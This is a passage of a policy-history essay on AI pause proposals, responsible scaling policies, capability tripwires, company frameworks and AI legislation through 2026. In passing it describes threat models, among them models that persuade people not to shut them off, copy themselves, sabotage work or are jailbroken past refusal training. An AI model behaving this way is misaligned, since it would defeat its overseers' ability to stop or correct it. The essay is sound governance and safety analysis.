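Conditions only partly answer the other objections. The contributor acknowledged that overhang and foreign competition still applied to a conditional pause, though with less force, because it would come later, when progress had slowed, and with broader support. The possibility of a pause that never ends, which Barnett wrote about, is harder to answer. In principle, a pause triggered by a tripwire ends when the safeguards are ready. But METR, then still ARC Evals, said that protection against a model able to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research, might need scientific breakthroughs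 that nobody can schedule. It suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in such a case. An endless halt therefore remains possible under a tripwire, but only once models reach the most dangerous abilities.

### A pause with a condition for resuming

On 14 October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2023), made the best-known version of the argument in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He began by disclosing that Anthropic employed him and that he had helped draft its responsible scaling policy. Before joining Anthropic, he had spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, so he knew first-hand the case for shutting everything down.

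Hubinger's main argument was that anyone who asks for a pause must have some idea of when it should end, so they should say what would end it and campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. In his view, someone without such a condition wants a permanent stop. He sympathized with that position but thought it unrealistic for the time being, and he believed the best way to get a permanent stop was still an RSP, with thresholds that were practically impossible to meet.

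He gave several political reasons. Companies and governments give up possible future benefits more readily than benefits they already enjoy, so they would more easily accept strict rules for models that do not exist yet. He also thought early commitments would count as victories, and that winning makes campaigners more influential. Once most developers had accepted a standard, governments would know what to do about the reckless minority. A tripwire would not provoke even people who thought language models would never become dangerous, because if they were right it would never take effect.

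Hubinger's plan distinguished two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something harmful if it tried, and he thought researchers could make such tests reliable with careful work, including extra training to bring out hidden abilities. A safety evaluation measures whether a model would try, for instance whether it would persuade people not to switch it off, and he said nobody yet knew how to do that well. He therefore proposed that policies leave an explicit gap where the safety test for the most dangerous models would go. If researchers learned to understand a model's inner workings in time, they could fill the gap. If not, development would stop there, and companies would have to move resources from building larger models to understanding the ones they had.

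That last step makes Hubinger's proposal stricter than its critics sometimes acknowledged. It also depends on companies or governments stopping when they reach the gap, when they would have the most to lose.

Hubinger was less fair to pause advocates. He called their advocacy "nebulous" and said nobody actually liked or was advocating the six-month proposal. But the March letter had set a condition for building more powerful systems, though a vague one, seven months before he advised pause advocates to name theirs. He improved on the letter by asking for a condition specific enough to test.

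### A compromise between people who disagree about the danger

Holden Karnofsky preferred a global pause but worked to get RSPs adopted, which was an unusual position in the debate. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, but wrote in a personal capacity. In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), published in late October 2023, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

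He thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current course, there was a 10 to 90 percent chance that misaligned AI would end up running the world. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a worldwide pause on research into more capable general models, production of the chips best suited to training them, and new algorithms for the same purpose. Developers could resume when it was clear how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would then stop again. He thought this process could plausibly take decades.

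But Karnofsky did not expect to get that pause, and he feared that campaigning for it would produce a partial one instead. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but not chips, algorithms or the techniques that make an existing model more capable after training. Rules that relied on honesty might lead cautious people to stop while reckless ones continued. If a partial pause collapsed, progress could be faster than if nobody had paused.

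He was open to some partial pauses. He thought a law passed by the U.S. Congress would probably be good if it capped training at the computing power of the best existing models and was meant to last until there was a scientific way to limit the risk. He thought this would be true even if enforcement was weak at first, because other countries would take notice. An executive order that the next president was likely to cancel would probably be bad, in his view. He said he had little confidence in either judgment. The two examples differ in how long the measure would last and how much public support it had, which suggests that he objected to a pause mostly because of what he expected to happen politically.

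Karnofsky saw RSPs as a way to get agreement from people who would never support his preferred pause. Some thought the dangers were remote or ridiculous. Others expected safety work to keep up, or cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He thought all of them could accept that a company should pause under certain conditions, and that supporters of stricter rules could then argue about the conditions. He also expected good regulation to be very hard to design, and wanted companies to make a first attempt that others could learn from.

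ARC Evals used similar reasoning in its appeal, thanking Karnofsky for help with the framing and crediting ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, with much of the intellectual content. Somebody who expects disaster and somebody who thinks it too early to worry can support the same RSP because they expect different test results. The pessimist expects the tests to find dangerous abilities soon and trigger a halt, while the skeptic expects clean results that allow training to continue, and stronger models that will show what the real threats are. ARC Evals added a condition in parentheses, that the evaluations must be "sufficiently accurate". If they are not, the pessimist loses far more, because training continues after a danger is missed.

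### What supporters of a pause objected to

The anonymous comment *Making safety commitments conditional on risks is nice*, posted under ARC Evals' announcement, argued that a developer can respond only to the risks it notices. Evaluations can show that a model is dangerous, the commenter wrote, but without fundamental breakthroughs they cannot show that one is safe, because testers may miss a dangerous ability by not looking in the right way. The commenter was unsure whether RSPs were sensible for a single lab or country to adopt, but certain that they were inadequate as a goal for the whole world.

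The AI researcher David Krueger raised a related objection under Hubinger's post. He argued that people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, such as prompting them to reason step by step, and that a model connected to other software can do things it cannot do alone. Testers would therefore have to anticipate what everyone who might later use the model could come up with. Hubinger admitted that his claim about reliable tests was "probably" too strong. He still thought the problem manageable, because such techniques seemed to add little compared with scaling, and because a developer could test directly for abilities like self-correction that would make a model easier to improve. If a model had those abilities, its developer could keep it in-house or share it only with partners whose own tools the developer could examine.

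Restricting access this way limits the damage users can do with an underestimated model. It protects much less against a model that is dangerous to its own developer, or against thieves who copy its weights. Karnofsky himself had cited theft as a reason to worry about training even slightly larger models, since people who obtained the weights could keep improving them.

Defenders and critics of RSPs also disagreed about how much warning there would be. One defender estimated that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, partly because clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before anything catastrophic happened. A skeptic replied that even near-perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of a few years at most, and estimated that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk from about 60 to 50 percent. The defender explained that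 the tenfold figure assumed international coordination to regulate AI. The estimate therefore did not apply to voluntary company policies, which were the only RSPs that existed at the time.

The most direct defense of the March letter came from aaguirre, a commenter on Hubinger's post. The username matches the name of Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, and the comment reads like an insider's, but it is signed only with the username. According to aaguirre, the institute had asked for a pause because companies were racing to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurance of safety, not because of any particular capability. The pause should still happen, aaguirre wrote, and should end only when there was a way to provide that assurance.

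The same commenter objected to the word "once" in the idea that a company pauses and then resumes once its safeguards are ready. The commenter argued that nobody should presume a pause will be temporary, because it might be impossible to make the next generation of systems safe. Nor should a company decide for itself when to pause or resume, since the competition that pushes it to scale would also push it to avoid pausing and to restart as soon as it could. The commenter wanted developers to have to satisfy outside organizations before going ahead. Hubinger and aaguirre were closer on this point than the tone of their argument suggests, because Hubinger also wanted governments to make strict RSPs compulsory. They differed over what should happen before governments acted.

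ARC Evals had partly conceded the point about competition by recommending a competitor clause. Adam Scholl, another commenter, argued that Amodei liked such policies partly because they constrained his company so little, and quoted him as saying in an interview that a responsible scaling plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary." The light constraints also made companies willing to sign.

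Greg Colbourn, who had wanted to act quickly after GPT-4, found it enraging that Hubinger called the demand for a pause unclear. He wrote that companies only had to stop building bigger AIs, and that everyone could work out later whether and how to restart. When labs said they didn't know how to respond, he compared them to fossil-fuel companies claiming not to know how to reduce climate change. Even so, he said he could support Hubinger's version with impossible thresholds if the idea of RSPs proved durable, though he thought AI had already passed the point at which work should stop.

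### The fear that a compromise would crowd out a ban

Some pause supporters thought the mere existence of RSPs did harm. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, who had signed the March letter, made this charge that autumn with a co-writer who signed as Gabe. Leahy and Gabe wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed a saner world would stop all progress toward human-level AI, but publicly promoted RSPs because those seemed achievable. As a result, they said, they had often heard that theirs was a minority view. They complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that ARC Evals had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

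They called this concealment lying. In the most upvoted reply, a commenter objected to that word and compared the concealment to a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but argues for $15 because it could pass. The campaigner would be dishonest only if they hid their preference for $20. Another commenter asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or the labs held the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. If they didn't, their silence needed no explanation.

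The minimum-wage comparison answers the charge of lying well, but it does not settle whether the compromise made the bolder demand harder to win. By the time ARC Evals published its account in September, a California state senator and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had already spoken of responsible scaling. Their interest might lead to binding rules, as Hubinger hoped, or they might conclude that companies had the problem under control.

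Karnofsky answered this concern openly, writing that people had asked him to state whether he supported a pause. His answer met much of what Leahy and Gabe demanded, though he did not mention them. He said that RSPs alone were not enough, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. If the public strongly favored regulation, he expected lawmakers to treat industry policies as a minimum. If it did not, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would be a large gain. He thought it wrong to oppose an improvement because people might mistake it for a solution. His argument is weakest if the public only mildly favors regulation and a plausible industry policy is enough to satisfy lawmakers.

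Readers' complaints about how one text treated conditional pauses did lead METR, then called ARC Evals, to revise the text's opening on 26 October 2023. In the new opening, the group predicts that voluntary commitments will be insufficient and rejects treating them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It adds in a footnote on the edit that opinions about pausing differed within the group. The phrase "pragmatic middle ground" does not appear in the revised version. ARC Evals did not identify the readers, so there is no proof that Leahy and Gabe prompted the edit, but they had made the same complaint in public.

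### How much the letter had to do with it

The texts of 2023 differ widely in how directly their writers dealt with the pause letter.

| Writer | Date in 2023 | Reference to the March letter |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 30 May | None in the sentence or the press release |
| Belrose | 16 September | Names it and criticizes it for leaving out hardware |
| METR, as ARC Evals | 26 September, revised 26 October | Speaks of "moratoriums" in general; the revision adds an immediate global pause |
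| Hubinger | 14 October | Dismisses "the six month pause proposal" without naming the letter |
| Karnofsky | Late October | Discusses pauses at length without naming it |
| Leahy and Gabe | Autumn | None; they cite Yudkowsky's call to shut everything down |

Hubinger's post is the best evidence that the pause letter influenced advocates of tripwires, because he offered RSPs as a better version of what pause supporters wanted and singled out the six-month proposal as something nobody liked. The contributor who argued for conditional pauses in September likewise described the alternative as a ban on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is the letter's limit. That contributor also used the success of the extinction statement, another response to the letter, to support the argument. The contributor cited its signatories as evidence that quiet persuasion inside the labs was working and as a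 reason to avoid public pressure.

The tests had a separate origin. Before GPT-4's release, ARC examined whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. OpenAI described that work when it launched the model, about a week before the date on the letter. In July 2023 several AI companies promised the White House that they would test for self-replication. ARC Evals would therefore have had evaluations to offer even if no one had called for a pause.

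Karnofsky explained that he had come to favor a pause within the previous few years because existing models had become good enough to teach researchers a great deal and close enough to dangerous that a modest increase in scale might be catastrophic. The letter's failure did not persuade him that a pause was desirable or that it was out of reach. He had already spent months helping companies adopt RSPs when people began asking where he stood on a pause, and pressure from pause supporters led him to write *We're Not Ready*.

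## How was a capability tripwire supposed to work?

Hubinger and Karnofsky wanted companies to stop when a model became dangerous. A usable rule had to specify which abilities counted, how to look for them, and what a company would do if it found them. METR, then called ARC Evals, published its general design a week after Anthropic adopted a policy. The general idea came first, though, since Anthropic had already thanked METR for substantial advice and credited the framework METR was developing with Christiano.

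### The five parts of a policy

METR wanted every RSP to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. A year later, Karnofsky worked through a close variant of METR's bioweapons example in more detail in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

A limit is a specific observation about a model that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe with the developer's current protections. In Karnofsky's version, a model reaches the limit when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Because the limit depends on the protections, a developer with excellent security could safely hold a model that would be unsafe for a careless developer to hold.

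The protections have to guard against both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around this training with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, and Karnofsky wrote that nobody knew when or whether researchers would solve that problem. Someone who steals the weights can undo the refusal training. A dangerous model is a hazard as soon as it exists, even if its developer never releases it, so a tripwire has to be able to stop training as well as sales.

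Evaluation is the hardest part. The ideal test would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of people who had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody could responsibly run it. Karnofsky described three substitutes:

- Volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans. This is informative but slow and expensive.
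- A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises volunteers by text message. This measures no particular model, but it shows where advice helps most, and testers can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.
- Testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This was the most common method in 2024.

Answering test questions is much easier than guiding somebody through making a weapon. A model that scores badly is therefore very unlikely to be a good adviser, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it would be one. In practice, a model usually crosses a tripwire because developers have lost evidence that it is safe, rather than because they have shown that it is dangerous. Developers can also set the tripwire to trigger early, while the model is still some way from the dangerous ability.

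A model may fail a test for an ability it has, as Krueger warned, so testers have to try hard to bring out its best performance. It may also pass without the ability because it has memorized similar problems, so test designers try to keep their questions off the public web.

The response is what the developer does when a model passes a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly. METR would let the developer keep the dangerous model under the best security it had. Under Karnofsky's stricter rule, a developer that could not put the safeguards in place should not store the model at all. He thought this would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs.

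METR's other example was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Such a model could work like a computer worm that also tricks people, and it might be impractical to shut down if it had even a few human helpers. Until society could cope with such models, METR wanted security good enough to stop thieves, and possibly the model itself, from taking the weights. A developer without that security might have to confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both.

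For accountability, METR wanted important stakeholders to be able to verify that a developer was keeping its promises, third parties to have chances to criticize the policy, and developers to avoid rushed or opaque changes to it. It hoped that within months more than one company would have a reasonably strong RSP, that outsiders would compare them, and that regulators could later adopt the tested practices and hire the people who had run them.

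### If rivals race ahead

To deal with careless rivals, METR proposed a competitor clause that would let a developer keep scaling once other remedies had failed. Using the clause would be embarrassing, because the company would have to admit that its own scaling was no longer safe and that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. It would still have to run rigorous tests, and would have to work with governments on limits that applied to every developer.

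The weakness is that the company itself would decide whether its rivals were dangerous enough to justify continuing, and it would do so when it had the most to lose by stopping. METR wanted it to be accountable for that choice but did not name anyone who could overrule the company.

Anthropic (2023) wrote a much narrower exception. It could imagine loosening its rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help in the defense. It would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary commercial competition would not justify loosening the rules. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could already do without advanced AI. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from that baseline, so a rival's dangerous model could not make an equally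 dangerous Claude acceptable.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It modeled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that U.S. laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, pairs a degree of danger with the precautions it requires.

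| Level | What the model can do | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic, like a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2, in 2023) | Gives early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Usage rules, refusal training, ways to report faults |
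| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early ability to operate and copy itself | Criminals and terrorists unlikely to steal the weights; states could do so only at significant expense | Expert attackers fail to get catastrophic help; automated monitoring |
| ASL-4 and above | Left undefined | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and to do the same for each later level. It compared this to building an airplane while flying it. The company didn't have to guess at rules for systems that did not yet exist, but it would be writing each new level shortly before it needed it.

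Anthropic counted a dangerous ability toward ASL-3 if somebody could bring it out with extra work costing less than 1 percent of the original training. A model could therefore reach ASL-3 even if it normally refused dangerous requests, because refusal training can almost certainly be removed for less than that. For self-copying, a model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50 percent of a listed set of tasks overall.

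Anthropic's testing schedule shows how a tripwire can give warning before a model becomes dangerous. The company measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements from tools and later training. It aimed to set each warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

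Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so the alarm should sound from 10 units onward. In the worst case, Anthropic tests at just under 10 and finds nothing. The next test comes at just under 40 and sounds the alarm, when the model still needs about 50% more compute to become dangerous. If Anthropic tested only at every sevenfold increase, the next test could come at nearly 70, after the model was already dangerous.

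The calculation works only if testers know how far a model is from a dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its scaling policy and reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict that distance with confidence.

If an alarm sounded before the ASL-3 protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training and find out why:

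- If the test had been too sensitive and the model was not close to the danger, the company would write better tests, update the policy and continue.
- If the model really was close, training would stay paused until the next level had a definition and the security measures were in place.
- If the model had already crossed the line, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior managers would consider deleting them.
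- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies.

The first of these gave Anthropic the most discretion, because the company would judge whether its own alarm was false even though it wanted to continue. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help govern the company. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to both every quarter. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

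Anthropic promised to pause both training and deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety rules. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

### Where OpenAI and Google drew their lines

OpenAI published its own system, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023 and credited responsible scaling policies as earlier work in the field. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. It would deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only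 if that rating was high or lower.

Crossing one of OpenAI's thresholds could therefore have three results. OpenAI would rate a model high if it let anyone with an introductory biology course create a known biological threat. Without adequate safeguards, OpenAI could not sell that model, but it could continue training it if it had tightened security against theft. Only a critical rating required OpenAI to stop training, for example if the model could help anyone at all create such a threat. If safeguards lowered the rating far enough, neither sales nor training had to stop. Anthropic would have put the model OpenAI rated high at ASL-3 and paused its training until the required security was in place.

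OpenAI was stricter in other ways. It planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, twice as often as Anthropic on that scale, and its rules applied to forecasts as well as results. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach a critical rating for cyberattacks within six months. OpenAI then stops the training until safeguards can keep the final rating at high or below. But the company also called a pause a last resort, and it allowed work that made a model safer to continue during a halt, though such work is hard to separate from other development in practice. The chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions, as Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported, and the board could reverse them.

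Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a given way. One example is significantly helping a non-expert develop a known biological threat. If a model set off an early warning before safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". Google said these measures were meant to keep models from reaching a critical level without suitable security, or from going into use without suitable safeguards. But one of the additional protocols was a more precise early-warning test, so Google could respond to a warning by refining the test instead of pausing and still follow the text.

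Google aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a buffer of the same size. In the example above, a model that barely avoided triggering the alarm at 10 units would next be tested at almost 60, with no margin left. Google also had not yet decided which safeguards to apply at each critical level, and it listed AI systems that act against people as a topic for later versions.

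| Company | Does crossing the line stop deployment? | Does it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Yes, until the model passes expert attack tests and the other safeguards are in place | Yes, until security for the weights is ready |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes, at high risk after mitigation | Only at critical risk after mitigation |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Possibly, or Google may add other protocols | Possibly, or Google may add other protocols |

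None of the three companies committed to getting outside permission before resuming. But OpenAI and Google left out a competitor clause, which made their first frameworks firmer in that respect than the design METR had recommended.

### Making one company's alarm stop the others

When a company halts because of its own tripwire, a competitor with a nearly identical model can carry on. Alaga and Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a remedy in *Coordinated pausing*, four days after ARC Evals published its tripwire design. They said their scheme differed from the March letter because it called for a halt each time a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. They thought the letter had probably contributed to a backlash against warnings about catastrophic risk.

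Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer whose model fails a test stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market, withholds related research, and notifies other developers, who take the same steps. Investigators then find out why the model failed and add safeguards, and everyone resumes when the model meets a safety standard, preferably one stricter than the standard for pausing. Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous a model must be to trigger the scheme or how similar another model must be to fall under it, which are the points companies would dispute most.

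The paper compared four ways to put the scheme into practice. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, hire the same outside auditor, or obey a law. The paper described a voluntary scheme as the easiest to start and the least reliable. A contract would bind companies more tightly, but a company could choose to break it and pay the penalty. For the near term, the paper favored the shared auditor because it would run the same tests on every model, tell the other companies about a failure, and decide when work could resume. ARC Evals was thought to be the only organization that could do this at the time. Eventually, the paper favored a legal requirement.

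Competition law was one of the main obstacles. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the U.S. Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints on trade. An agreement among the leading AI companies to stop making better models closely resembles an agreement to limit output. Alaga and Schuett warned that American courts might not accept public benefit as a defense.

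They suggested that companies make their commitments independently, without discussing them, and report dangerous findings without mentioning any plan to pause. An auditor or regulator could pass on the warnings, so that competitors never had to talk to each other. They also advised companies to avoid terms on price or output, not to punish companies that stayed out, and to consult the authorities beforehand. They were not antitrust lawyers and asked for a proper legal analysis. Independent promises carry less legal risk because no company can hold another to them, which also makes them weaker.

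A coordinated halt could also tempt companies to report false dangers, either to hold back competitors when they were ahead or to catch up when they were behind. Alaga and Schuett hoped that open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make this too risky. A pause also might not stop progress, because some safety techniques, such as training on human feedback, make models more capable.

### Sixteen companies in Seoul

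At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a single set of commitments for AI companies. They did not ask the companies to agree with each other on when to stop. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates.

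Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the signatory would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", signatories would not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, but 14 months later they and their main competitors signed a text that provided for a halt.

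The promise was voluntary, however, and each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate". A company that set a very high threshold could therefore keep its promise without ever having to stop. Companies could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, though they should still share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

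The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reported that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. The agreement did not set a standard that companies had to meet.

### A general rule for companies and governments

Karnofsky's Carnegie paper of September 2024 used the term "if-then commitments" for the general mechanism, whether it appeared in a corporate policy or a government regulation. He argued that these commitments would give legislators tested practices to copy and help companies plan. A company that expected a dangerous ability in a certain number of years would know how long it had to build defenses against jailbreaks and theft. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies competed on safeguards because they could not sell powerful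 models without them.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the drawbacks of any commitment might outweigh its benefits, depending on the danger it addressed and how its author defined that danger. Which dangers to choose remained an open question, and Karnofsky (2024) returned to it in a follow-up paper that December.

Some supporters of the March 2023 pause letter also accepted conditional halts. In 2024 Bengio, who had signed the letter, joined Hinton and others in recommending if-then commitments in *Science*, according to the forum essay *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*.

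### What reached the statute book

American states and the European Union adopted the companies' frameworks, but only some of their measures gave authorities the power to stop a model.

| Measure | Status in 2026 | What developers must do | Can the state compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Would have required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits | It could have: the attorney general could have asked a court to block a dangerous release |
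| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | In force | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories of the code also write a framework | Yes, for sale in the EU; there is no express power to stop training |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | No; fines only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents | No; fines only |

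SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was the most ambitious of the American bills. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down fully and a protocol that stated when it would do so. The bill would also have banned commercial or public release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Under the bill, unlike under the companies' own frameworks, a court could have judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

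A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Most of its requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply, and how they decide whether to deploy a model. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The state cannot dictate a company's thresholds or order it to stop.

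In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a stronger measure, a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amended act omits the prohibition.

The EU has the most direct power. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks the developers of the most advanced models to define levels of risk in advance and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the binding AI Act requires every developer of such a model to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict a model,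 withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer could still train the model and sell it outside the EU.

California's approach gives companies a reason to avoid promises like Anthropic's. A company that writes a pause into its framework must keep to it or risk a fine, while one that promises less has less to comply with. Either company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

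## Did the tripwires stop anything when models reached them?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several times that a model had reached one of their thresholds or that they could no longer rule this out. Almost every time, they released the model with stronger safeguards. The only halt either company linked to a threshold was OpenAI's partial stop to internal work on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026. The broader training stops of that year followed incidents or management decisions, and by then both companies had weakened their promises to stop.

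| Date | What the developer announced | Did training stop? | What happened to the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can no longer show that new models fall short of its threshold for chemical and biological weapons | No halt announced | Went ahead with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July–August 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent, and then GPT-5, as High risk for biology, as a precaution | No halt announced | Went ahead with added safeguards |
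| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High risk for cyberattacks, as a precaution | No halt announced | Went ahead with added safeguards |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic judges that Claude Opus 4.6 cannot yet automate a junior researcher's job, but finds this harder to establish | No halt announced | Went ahead; Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage |
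| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that GPT-6 Astra is Critical for cyberattacks | Partly: OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Not yet released |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks | No new halt announced | Began two days later, with full hacking abilities limited to a small group |

### What the alarms changed

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that its models gave little help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, though it also had no convincing evidence that the danger was high. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous content.

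Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, believes the company would not have protected its models this well without something like an RSP. The classifiers required work from many departments. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products without making the products slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure that partners selling Claude on their own platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy made clear that the work had to happen. Karnofsky has an interest in defending a policy he worked on, but he also said he was unsure whether the protection was worth so much effort.

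He called the effect on security mixed. Anthropic hired and built more, but concentrated on a few measures, especially limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a model's weights. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard was meant to achieve.

This counts as a success under METR's design, because a developer that has its safeguards ready in time never has to stop. It does not show what Anthropic would have done if the classifiers had failed. OpenAI's High ratings also don't show whether a developer would stop, because OpenAI had never promised to stop training at that level, only to withhold a model until it had adequate safeguards.

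The threshold at issue in February 2026 concerned AI research. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company's policy at the time required a detailed written case explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. It had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the threshold.

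### Nine versions of a promise

Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promises to pause whenever safeguards fall behind, with an exception for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a broader competitor clause; stops treating self-copying as a trigger for ASL-3; loosens the testing rules |
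| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI-research threshold in two; drops the promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause; separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause in other circumstances |
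| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI-research threshold; limits the full risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

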